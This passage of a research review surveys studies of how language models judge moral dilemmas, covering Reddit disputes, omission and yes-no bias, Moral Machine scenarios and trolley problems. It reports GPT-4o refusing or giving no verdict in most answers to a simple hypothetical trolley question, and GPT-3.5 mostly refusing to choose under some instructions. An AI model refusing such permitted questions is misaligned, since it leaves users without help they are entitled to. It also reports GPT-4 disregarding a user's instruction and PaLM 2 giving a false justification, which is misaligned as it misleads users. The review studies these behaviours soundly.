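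Newer models also differed. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used the 1,000 most disputed posts from early 2025. Judging alone, GPT-4.1 put the other party at fault in about 76% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 52% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 27%. Gemini's figure rose to about 51% when its instructions described the task as a debate, even though it had not seen another model's answer.

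These experiments all made the models choose a label, which a chatbot's users rarely do. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on a balanced sample of posts. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38% of cases when they had to give a verdict first and then explain it, but in only 9% when they received the post with no instructions. Without instructions, 21% of the replies to unaltered posts contained no clear verdict. A model that often blames the narrator in a test may therefore do so much less often when a user simply describes a conflict.

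### How far the forum can stand for people

Reddit's users are mostly young, tend to be male and educated, and lean liberal or libertarian, according to research that Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite. People who feel wronged are also more likely to post than people who have obviously behaved badly, which helps explain why most posters get a favourable verdict. A model that matched the forum perfectly would reproduce this group's views of family quarrels and workplace disputes, but that would be little evidence of how well it matched doctors on a question of treatment.

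The 32 commenters can also read one another's replies, so their verdicts are not independent. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the forum, showed some of them how its users' verdicts had split, and then asked everyone again. Of those who saw the split, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw nothing about other people's views. Seeing the split also made some people more confident, so it could narrow or widen disagreement.

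*Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments in over 6,000 threads before and after Reddit displayed the majority's verdict. Later commenters tended to agree with the majority on whether the verdict should be favourable or unfavourable, but they were less likely to use its exact label. For example, they might say that no one was at fault instead of blaming the other party. Russo and colleagues excluded such verdicts, but they were rare enough that this probably made little difference.

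The retelling of the posts is a more serious concern. Commenters judged the original posts but models judged the retold versions, so any effect of the retelling would appear as a difference between people and models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of the models' verdicts, compared with about 8% when the models judged the same text again. Verdicts that no one was at fault were especially likely to change. Their study used different models and five labels, so its figures don't show how much of the gap Russo and colleagues found came from the retelling, but the effect could be substantial.

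The filter could also have skewed the sample. It removed more than nine in ten posts, keeping only those whose style GPT-4o mini didn't recognise. Posts about popular subjects on the forum, such as weddings and in-laws, may have been easier to recognise and so more likely to be removed.

According to the preprint, the posts were newer than the GPT models' training data, so those models are unlikely to have memorised the particular verdicts. But they could still have learned from years of older posts how the forum usually reacts to a stingy brother or a controlling husband, and the filter could not remove any such knowledge. Some of the close agreement on clear cases may come from this familiarity. A test on dilemmas from a community whose discussions were not in the training data would help to show how much.

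## The preference for doing nothing and for answering no

A model's advice not to kill an injured deer could reflect a judgment about killing or just a preference for doing nothing. One question can't show which, so Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ask two in *OMIT the Action*. In both, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver to decide, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend. The two versions differ only in the default, which is what happens if the driver does nothing.

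| Have the friend kill the deer? | Stop the friend from killing it? | What the pair of answers shows |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Omission bias: the driver does nothing, so the deer suffers on in one version and dies in the other |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias: the driver steps in both times, again with opposite outcomes |
| Yes | No | A steady preference for killing the deer |
| No | Yes | A steady preference for not killing it |

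Omission bias here means choosing inaction under both wordings of a case, even though the rewording reverses which outcome inaction produces. A model that answered by tossing a coin would give each of the four possible pairs of answers a quarter of the time, so it would show omission bias in 25% of cases without favouring inaction. The omission rate is therefore weak evidence of a preference for inaction unless the model chooses action under both wordings much less often.

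People also favour inaction. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains that they tend to think causing harm directly is worse than passively allowing it. In the usual sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian choice also requires someone to act, so a person who refuses may object to the sacrifice or just be reluctant to step in. Reversing the default, so that the sacrifice happens unless someone intervenes, helps to separate these explanations. But answering "no" to both versions isn't always a mistake. A driver might believe it is wrong to order a killing and also wrong to interfere with a friend who has taken responsibility for one.

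In both deer questions, "no" means doing nothing, so a model that favoured the word "no" would appear to have omission bias. An example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* avoids this problem. You are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. The two questions are "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Staying is the passive choice in both, so someone who prefers inaction answers "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Answering "no" to both is contradictory. Yes-no bias is a tendency to favour one answer word however the question is phrased.

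### People and four models on the same dilemmas

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for both biases in four studies. The first compared how 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. Thirteen dilemmas set an action's good and bad consequences against a moral rule, in situations such as assisted suicide or whistleblowing. The other nine were collective action problems, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the greater good, such as whether to save water during a drought.

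In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that they favoured it whether or not the action would break a moral rule. Strict rule-following is therefore a poor explanation, since it would not lead a model to avoid actions that broke no rule.

In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but some of that altruism may be a preference for inaction. According to 404 Media, when people answered questions about helping others, they chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. If both kinds of question were equally common, the models would choose the altruistic option in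 about 75% of cases and people in about 50%, even though the two were about equally altruistic when altruism required action. Such a model would almost always recommend that someone stay in a job they hate that helps many people, but would be much less likely to recommend that they leave a pleasant job to take such a job.

For the second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways and recruited 474 new participants. The models again favoured inaction. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the wording changed, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

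In the third study, 491 people answered questions about everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?". Some questions asked about doing something and others about not doing it. Switching between a "yes" and a "no" wording changed the answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and by between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. Around an even split, a 33.7-point difference would move support for an option from about 67% to about 33%. Dolan adds that people showed neither bias clearly in these everyday cases.

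In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the two biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained on people's responses in psychology experiments. The chatbot showed both biases strongly and the other two did not. Centaur had also been fine-tuned, so fine-tuning in itself can't be the cause. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from training models to be chatbots.

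That could happen because a person who rates one reply at a time may well prefer the cautious "no, I wouldn't". The rater doesn't see the reply to the reversed question, so can't mark the model down for contradicting itself. Maier told Dolan that asking people how much they like a model's answers is not enough to detect such biases, and that developers should test for inconsistency directly.

The evidence that chatbot training causes the bias comes from a single family of models, and it doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. The pretrained model's lack of bias also doesn't mean that it judged well, because a model that answered almost at random would have no preference for inaction either.

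### The word, its position and the verdict

A model that answers "yes" may be drawn to the verdict, to the word itself, or to its position, since questions often print "yes" first. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Huang ran 1.35 million trials, mostly in July and August 2026, on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Several models were tested at more than one level of step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas came word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials.

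Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. Suppose that the action is helping someone to die. Let p₊ be how often the model supports helping when "yes" is the supportive answer, and p₋ how often it does so when "no" is. Two quantities follow:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

A model that supports assisted dying 90% of the time, whether asked if it approves or if it opposes, has a stance of 0.8 and a pull of 0. A model that answers "no" to each question 80% of the time has a stance of 0 and a pull of −0.6. It favors neither side on assisted dying but has a strong tendency to answer "no".

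Huang then reversed the printed order to "no or yes". This reverses any preference for a position but leaves a preference for a word unchanged, so half the sum of the two pulls measures the effect of the word, and half their difference measures the effect of position. The word "yes" still coincides with an affirmative verdict, so Huang also had the models answer with letters. A stood for yes in some trials and for no in others, and the order of the letters also varied. Huang uses the term "verdict attachment" for any remaining preference for the affirmative verdict, whichever letter stands for it.

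The table shows three models with reasoning switched off. Negative numbers are pulls towards "no" or towards the option printed last.

| Model | Pull with "yes" printed first | Part due to the word | Part due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

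The two Claude models had by far the largest apparent yes-no biases, but almost all of the effect came from the answer word and its position. Neither model clearly favoured negative verdicts. When Sonnet 4.5 answered with letters, it leaned towards B by about 0.40, whatever B stood for. Similarly, *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to earlier moral tests could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

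This surface effect can still do harm. When a user asks Sonnet 4.5 a yes-or-no question, the answer depends heavily on the phrasing, even though the model isn't biased against the proposal itself.

GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite problem. In plain yes-or-no questions, its net pull was close to zero, and it would have passed a standard test with reversed questions. But when it answered with letters, it strongly favoured the affirmative verdict, whether Huang asked if it approved or if it opposed. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same pattern less strongly. This matters most to developers who have models report their judgments as codes.

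The result for Luna also depends on the words "approve" and "oppose". In a further test, Huang replaced them with two complete questions about opposite courses of action, which is closer to Cheung and colleagues' rewording. Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The pull towards "no" grew with the same change, to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.94 for Haiku 4.5.

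Huang has some evidence that being torn doesn't explain the models' pull towards "no". A person who is torn might neither approve of an assisted death nor oppose it, and so honestly answer "no" both times without contradiction. But the models nearly always chose a side when they could answer freely. GPT-5.4 mini was also close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, similar to Sonnet 4.5, which was close to undecided on all 18, but GPT-5.4 mini's answers showed almost no pull towards "no".

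More reasoning often helped, though unevenly. It reduced Sonnet 4.5's pull by 0.70 and Luna's verdict attachment from 0.42 to 0.22. But models don't always reason when asked to. At the "low" setting, Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls.

The very large number of trials gives a precise measure of how the models answer these 18 dilemmas, but another 18 might give different averages. Huang could also use only 43% of Sonnet 4.5's complete sets of yes-or-no answers, because many of its replies didn't fit the required format.

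### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang's remedy is to have the model say in its own words what it would do, instead of answering with a code. A separate model then classifies the reply as choosing the option with the better consequences, choosing the option that follows the rule, or making no clear choice.

Huang collected 23,035 such replies from 21 of the configurations and gave them to two judge models from different companies. Both judges found a clear choice in 97.5% of the replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored, and never recorded opposite choices. Swapping the order of the options given to the judges didn't reverse any verdict. The free-text choices also correlated with separate ratings of how acceptable each option was, typically at 0.87.

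The models had instructions to choose a single course of action. Users seldom give such instructions, and without them models don't always reach a clear verdict. Huang suggests sending unclear replies to a person instead of forcing them into one category or the other.

Letting a model answer in free text removes its bias toward a particular answer word, but can't remove a preference for inaction. A model writing a full paragraph could still advise the driver to leave things as they are in both versions of the deer case. Huang varied how the questions were asked but did not set out to test whether a model keeps the same preference when the default changes.

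### A larger test of inaction, without people

OMIT, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues that contains the deer case, does test this. They had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 680 grey scenarios in MoralChoice as a pair with opposite defaults, which gave 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1 mini answered every pair in five roles, each based on a different moral philosophy, such as Bentham's utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. The researchers kept the 218 pairs on which at least one role consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite.

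The researchers tested eight models and later added five more. The table shows the percentage of pairs in each category for eight of the 13.

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Steady preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2 | 2.3 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |
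| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0 | 8.7 | 85.3 |

In each of the three model families where Lee and colleagues compared sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. For example, the rate for Llama 3.1 was 49% at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 11% at 70 billion. But a model with a low omission rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave contradictory answers in 29% of pairs, mostly by intervening both times.

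The researchers' choice of scenarios makes these rates higher than they would be for ordinary grey questions. The first eight models averaged 30% on the selected pairs, but about 17% on a random sample of all usable pairs.

No people answered OMIT's scenarios, so it can't show whether any of these models favours inaction more than people do. Lee and colleagues used no crowdworkers, so no outside panel confirmed that the two versions of each scenario differ only in the default. Because "no" means inaction in every question, a preference for the word "no" could account for some of the omission bias.

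The researchers also tried four prompts that might reduce the bias. These are the average percentages for the first eight models.

| Prompt | Omission bias | Action bias | Steady preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0 | 6.2 | 63.7 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0 | 14.3 | 71.7 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 20.7 | 11.1 | 68.2 |
| Give a tentative answer, argue against it, then decide | 40.4 | 5.3 | 54.3 |
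| Give a tentative answer, imagine the opposite default, then decide | 56.7 | 1.3 | 42.0 |

In one scenario, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving medicine to poor patients for free. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 70B would neither report the colleague nor, in a second version, withdraw a report that was ready to send. When it reasoned step by step, it favoured keeping the patients supplied in both versions.

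With step-by-step reasoning, the two kinds of bias became about equally common, so the models no longer leaned towards inaction on average. Their consistency improved much less, and they still contradicted themselves in 28% of pairs, down from 36%.

Asking a model to imagine the opposite default nearly doubled the omission rate instead of lowering it. Lee and colleagues think that a model that answers "no" early then produces reasons for that answer, whereas one that starts from a principle can apply it to either version. Their check gives this only partial support. Among pairs that had shown omission bias before the step-by-step prompt, language about principles appeared in 61% of the cases where the model became consistent, but also in 62% of those where it switched to intervening in both versions. And stating a principle first raised Llama 3.1 8B's omission rate from 49% to 90%.

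### How much of the 2025 finding holds

The preference for inaction is still common. Ten of the 13 models in OMIT, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-4.6, showed more omission bias than action bias. GPT-4o was one of the three exceptions, although Cheung and colleagues had found a strong preference for inaction in a group of models that included it. The two studies used different dilemmas, which may explain the discrepancy, or OpenAI may have updated the model between them. Huang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for the option printed first had shifted by 0.09 in seven weeks, although the model's name stayed the same.

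The evidence that models favour inaction more than people do still comes from the four models that Cheung and colleagues tested, all from 2024 or earlier. The claim is well supported for those models, because the study compared them with three separate samples of people. Neither Huang nor Lee and colleagues recruited people for a new comparison, so the claim is not yet established for current models.

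The tendency to answer "no" depends on the model and its settings. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 shows a stronger tendency than any reported in 2025, GPT-5.6-Luna shows almost none, and Sonnet 5 leans slightly toward "yes". The strength of the tendency can also differ between tests of the same model. Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to both versions of only 18% of the OMIT pairs, far fewer than one would expect from its answers to Huang's questions.

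### Inaction in medical and safety advice

A preference for inaction can lead a model to recommend surgery as well as to advise against it, so it is not the same as caution, which might be welcome in medicine. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that advises going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advises against arranging the same operation for the same patient when it isn't. The advice depends on whether the operation has already been booked.

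The same would apply to a supervisor who suspects a fault in a machine. A model with omission bias advises leaving the machine as it is. That leaves the workers exposed to the danger if the machine is running but keeps them safe if it is already off, so anyone who saw only the second case would think the model was careful.

The scale of the problem depends on the model and on how hard the cases are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the default in both versions of 18% of the selected OMIT pairs and 8% of a random sample. If medical cases behaved similarly, which nobody has shown, a hospital that asked the model about 100 contested cases could expect it to favor whichever plan was already in place in about 8 to 18 of them. The hospital could not identify those cases from a single reply to each.

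A hospital could check beforehand whether a model prefers inaction by giving it each past case twice, once with the operation booked and once without. It would also need to vary the wording so that "yes" sometimes means leaving the plan alone, because otherwise a tendency to answer "no" would look the same as a preference for inaction. In everyday use, a doctor could describe both treatments and ask which is better for the patient, without mentioning which one is scheduled.

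Leaving out the schedule sometimes removes relevant information. Cancelling an operation on the day wastes an operating slot and may distress a patient who has prepared for it, so a good adviser might reasonably need a stronger case for cancelling than for never booking. A model's advice may therefore change a little when the operation is already booked. If the advice reverses even when cancelling would be free and easy, something other than the medical facts changed it.

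## Sacrificing one to save several: driverless cars and courts

Doing nothing may leave an animal to suffer in the deer case, and it leaves five people to die in the best-known dilemmas of moral philosophy. In the switch dilemma, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, which Judith Jarvis Thomson described in 1985, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Each rescue kills one person and saves five, so someone who counted only lives would act in both.

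Most people accept killing one man to save five if it means throwing a switch to divert a train, but not if it means throwing him onto the track. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) collects figures from earlier experiments by the legal scholar John Mikhail, in which 75 of 103 people (73%) accepted throwing the switch and only 6 of 59 (10%) accepted throwing the man. A traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which condemns harm used as a means more severely than harm merely foreseen. Mikhail also tested this distinction with the switch alone. Diverting the train was acceptable to 48% of people when the body of the man on the side track would slow it down, and to 62% when a heavy object behind him would do so and his death was only a side effect.

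### Models take the Moral Machine survey

Edmond Awad and colleagues applied such dilemmas to driverless cars in the Moral Machine, an online survey they published in 2018. It gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a car's brakes fail and the participant chooses who dies. For example, the car can carry on and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of lives, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether the potential victims are people or pets.

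A single answer doesn't show which factor decided it. Researchers therefore look at thousands of answers and calculate how much each factor changes a group's chance of survival. For age, the calculation is:

effect of age = P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)

An effect of 0 means age makes no difference, and an effect of 1 means the young always survive instead of the old.

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, put up to 50,000 scenarios to each of four models from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and a small Llama 2. Most of the models, like people, spared humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. People also slightly favour women over men and pedestrians over passengers, but these preferences were much stronger in every model except Llama 2. GPT-4 also had stronger preferences than people for saving humans, larger groups and those who obeyed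 the law.

As with the Reddit verdicts, some of this difference comes from comparing one decision-maker with a crowd. If four people in five always save the larger group and the fifth ignores numbers, the effect of numbers is 0.8 for the crowd but 1 for a model that always decides as the majority does.

PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group. When Takemoto asked why, it often replied, falsely, that fewer people would die.

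Later studies tested many more models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* covered 52, and found that larger open models were closer to people but that new versions of a model were not consistently closer than old ones. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, then tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters. The study combines the nine effects into one distance from people:

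D = √ Σₛ (humanₛ − modelₛ)²

Here s stands for each of the nine factors in turn. The distance shrank as the number of parameters, S, grew:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

By this formula, a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people's judgments, and a model about 1,000 times larger is half as far from them. Models that reason step by step were also closer, especially among the smaller models. Size explained only about half of the variation between models, and the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates from outside the companies.

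*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that the preferences of models including GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two versions of Llama 3 also changed with the language of the prompt. The researchers had expected a model's answers in a given language to match the moral preferences of the people who speak it, but they didn't. A carmaker therefore couldn't adapt a model to local opinion just by translating the question.

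### What survives a change of labels

Oh and Demberg argued that the early results were largely due to the format of the questions. They repeated Takemoto's 2024 experiment with the same Llama 2 model and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with letters, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and most of its apparent preferences reversed.

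A model that always gives the same label ignores what the options contain, so it should show no preferences. It seemed to have some because the outcomes were not evenly split between the two labels. In scenarios that pitted people against pets, Case 1 was the option that spared the pets about three times out of four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to prefer pets to people by about 50 percentage points.

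Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios and asked four open models about them in 16 formats, some of which differed only in punctuation. The most consistent model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of the scenarios.

That standard is severe, because a single change that gives different results from the rest can ruin the score. When one pair of formats printed the second label before the first, the same model made many more errors, even when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. Without that change, the results depend heavily on what is at stake. Oh and Demberg compared the model's original answer with its answers to each altered prompt, once with "Case" labels and once with letters. When the scenarios differed only in the number of lives, the three answers disagreed about 14% of the time on average. The figure was about 10% for people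 against pets, but 67% for women against men, close to the 75% random answers would produce.

The larger models' preferences for saving more lives and for saving people over pets hold up fairly well, but their preferences between women and men, or between fit and unfit people, mostly do not. GPT-4 still showed fairly consistent preferences on the balanced scenarios, though many differed from those in the 2024 study. Oh and Demberg didn't test GPT-4 on the 16 formats, so their results don't show how stable its preferences were.

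Their criticism also affects the interpretation of the later finding about size. Small models often choose an option by its label, so their answers are far from people's whatever the models have learned about morality. Part of the improvement with size may come simply from larger models processing the options more accurately.

### Making a model less sure

People strongly prefer saving more lives but are much more evenly divided on whether a car should swerve or carry on. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' confidence varies in the same way. They gave 32 open models 1,000 scenarios for each of the nine factors. They ended the prompt with the word "Case" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2", instead of sampling answers.

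Most models were about equally confident across factors. Confidence varied much more from model to model. Most of Google's Gemma models were very confident in their choices, while Meta's Llama models were less so.

The researchers then added randomness through dropout, switching off a small, random share of each model's attention weights, which control how much each part of a text influences the others. With 10% of the weights switched off, the judgments of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people's. Llama 3.1 70B's distance fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

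Kwon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overconfidence, but their own measurements suggest another explanation. They divided each model's uncertainty into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within scenarios + mutual information

Total entropy is highest when a model uses "1" and "2" equally often over the whole set of scenarios. The average entropy within scenarios measures the model's uncertainty about each one, and mutual information measures how much its answer depends on the scenario. A model that gives "1" a 90% probability in every scenario has a total entropy of 0.47 bits, all of it within scenarios. If it gives "1" a 90% probability in half the scenarios and "2" a 90% probability in the other half, the total rises to 1 bit, but the average within scenarios is still 0.47 bits.

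Dropout similarly raised total entropy and mutual information but left the average entropy within scenarios almost unchanged. The models therefore used the two labels more evenly, and their answers depended more on the scenario, but their confidence in individual answers stayed about the same on average. This looks more like a weaker bias towards one label, the fault Oh and Demberg had found, than like human doubt.

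Kwon and colleagues question whether developers should want models to resemble people in this way. Dropout made some models' judgments less like people's on particular factors, such as age and species. Random variation could also be dangerous in a system that makes a high-stakes decision only once.

### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

Some psychologists have argued that people who deliberate make more utilitarian judgments. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported a similar difference between two OpenAI models. The reasoning model o1-mini chose to sacrifice one person far more often than GPT-4o, which answers without a separate reasoning stage.

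*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and three other models. The original prompt contained a statement that the model knew the trolley problem, the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Himmelreich also tried three variations, one with "yes" and "no" in reverse order, one with a full description of the scenario, and one asking whether the act was morally permissible. Each figure in the table is the percentage of "yes" responses among 100 answers. The reasoning models are o3-mini and o3.

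| | Original | Order reversed | Described in full | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Switch: GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch: o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge: o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

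In the switch case, the difference between reasoning models and other models disappears once the wording changes. GPT-4o had seemed reluctant to pull the lever, but 69% of its answers to the original prompt were refusals or gave no clear verdict. Himmelreich thinks that a request for personal advice triggers the model's safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because describing the scenario in full also raised the share of answers in favour of pulling the lever to 100%, and this variation was meant to change only how the prompt introduced the dilemma.

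Some evidence from the footbridge case supports the original claim. When the scenario was described in full, o3-mini would push the man 71% of the time and o3 43% of the time, while the other two models never would. But o3 found pushing permissible in only 9% of its answers, compared with 92% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's figure means little, because in the switch case it also said "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

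The answers also varied by date. On 5 March, GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original switch question 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version of the model, given the same prompt, did so 14% of the time. Himmelreich suspects a change in the company's safety filters or another part of the system around the model. OpenAI sends developers a code called the system fingerprint with each answer, which should reveal such changes, but Himmelreich did not record it.

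### Telling a model which principle to apply

If a model's default verdict is unsuitable, its user might simply tell it which principle to follow. Engel and colleagues tested this with 41 short dilemmas and three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini. They asked each model to intervene or do nothing, and repeated every question between 25 and 100 times at each setting. In some runs they gave no principle, and in others they added one of three instructions:

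- The deontological instruction makes human dignity absolute. It forbids weighing lives against each other, however many an action would save.
- The balancing instruction also starts from dignity, but allows the model to weigh it against other considerations, including the number of lives.
- The utilitarian instruction is to save as many lives as possible.

Without an instruction, the models intervened in 64% of their answers, while people averaged 52%. The next table shows how often GPT-4 and o3-mini intervened under each instruction. For GPT-3.5, it shows how often the model refused to choose, which was its main response to two of the instructions.

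| Instruction | GPT-3.5 refused | GPT-4 intervened | o3-mini intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 79% | 76% |
| Deontological | 69% | 70% | 13% |
| Balancing | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Utilitarian | 5% | 87% | 82% |

Engel and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 largely did not follow the deontological instruction, while o3-mini followed it but did not balance the two concerns. In the switch dilemma, GPT-4 diverted the trolley every time, whatever the instruction. o3-mini never diverted it under the deontological instruction but did so 96% of the time under the balancing instruction.

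GPT-4's disobedience had an exception on the footbridge, where the deontological instruction stopped it from ever pushing the man. Under that instruction, treating a person as a mere means violates their dignity. Pushing the man uses him as a means, whereas the person on the side track happens to be in the way. GPT-4's answers are consistent with that part of the instruction but hard to reconcile with the ban on weighing lives.

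The model o3-mini also followed the deontological instruction crudely. In seven of the 41 dilemmas, intervening saves somebody and kills nobody. In one of them, the only harm from saving a man is that an Amazon package arrives late. A ban on trading lives gives no reason to let him die. Those seven make up 17% of the dilemmas, but o3-mini intervened in only 13% of its answers under the instruction, so it must have let people die in some cases where saving them would have killed nobody.

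It is harder to tell whether o3-mini failed to balance dignity against the number of lives saved. The instruction doesn't specify how much weight dignity should have, so a model could weigh it carefully and still favor saving five lives over one. o3-mini's answers hardly changed when the instruction was added, so the model probably took little account of the instruction, but showing that it got the balance wrong would require more definite weights.

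### The weak human baseline

The human data are much less reliable than the models' 65,575 answers. For many of the dilemmas, they come from players of an online game on the website neal.fun. The rest come from Mikhail's experiments, where samples were often small. The figure for the exact footbridge wording that Engel and colleagues used comes from only two people, neither of whom accepted pushing the man. That figure is unreliable, but Mikhail's larger samples for similar cases show the same tendency, so the contrast with the switch case is sound.

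Other figures look wrong, such as the 30% human intervention rate in a dilemma where throwing a switch saves five men and harms nobody. It is hard to believe that 70% of people would let the five die, so Mikhail's participants may have been answering a different question.

Another dilemma is confusingly worded. A surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others, but according to the printed text, pulling the lever means the surgeon does nothing. GPT-4 nearly always chose to intervene. Engel and colleagues count this as a utilitarian choice, but given this wording, GPT-4 may have been choosing to spare the patient.

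Intervention is also an imperfect measure of utilitarian judgment across the whole set, because in some dilemmas intervening kills more people than it saves. In one, pulling the lever saves a best friend but kills five strangers. The 12-point difference between people and models is therefore weak evidence of how much more utilitarian the models are. It also doesn't contradict the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, since they tested different models on different dilemmas. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found that people and models both tended to reject sacrifices in morally complex dilemmas, but models were more sensitive than people to whether the harm was personal.

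The differences between instructions are better evidence because they don't depend on the human figures. But Engel and colleagues used only one wording for each instruction, and Himmelreich's results show how much wording can matter.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also estimated how many people would intervene in each dilemma. On average, GPT-3.5's estimates were too high and GPT-4's were about right. But GPT-4 chose to intervene much more often than people did when it made the decision itself, so a model that can estimate people's choices doesn't necessarily make the same ones.

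The published version of the study added four models from other companies. According to its summary of the results, reproduced in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgments were closest to people's, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had a strong utilitarian bias and responded little to the instructions.

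### Why courts need more than agreement with people

Judges already use language models. In 2023, the English appeal judge Lord Justice Birss described using ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and called it "jolly useful". Unlike a recommendation, a summary can leave the moral choice to the judge. Judges have less freedom than an ordinary person with a dilemma, because they have to apply the choice that the legislature or, in common-law countries, earlier courts have made, even when they or most of the public would prefer another.

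Courts have disagreed about whether killing some people to save others can be justified. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked aircraft before it could hit a building. The court held that human dignity rules out sacrificing the passengers to save people on the ground. The English court in *Dudley and Stephens* (1884) likewise held that shipwrecked sailors could not justify killing one person to save others. But in *United States v. Holmes* (1842), an American court accepted that killing an innocent person could be justified in immediate and overwhelming danger.

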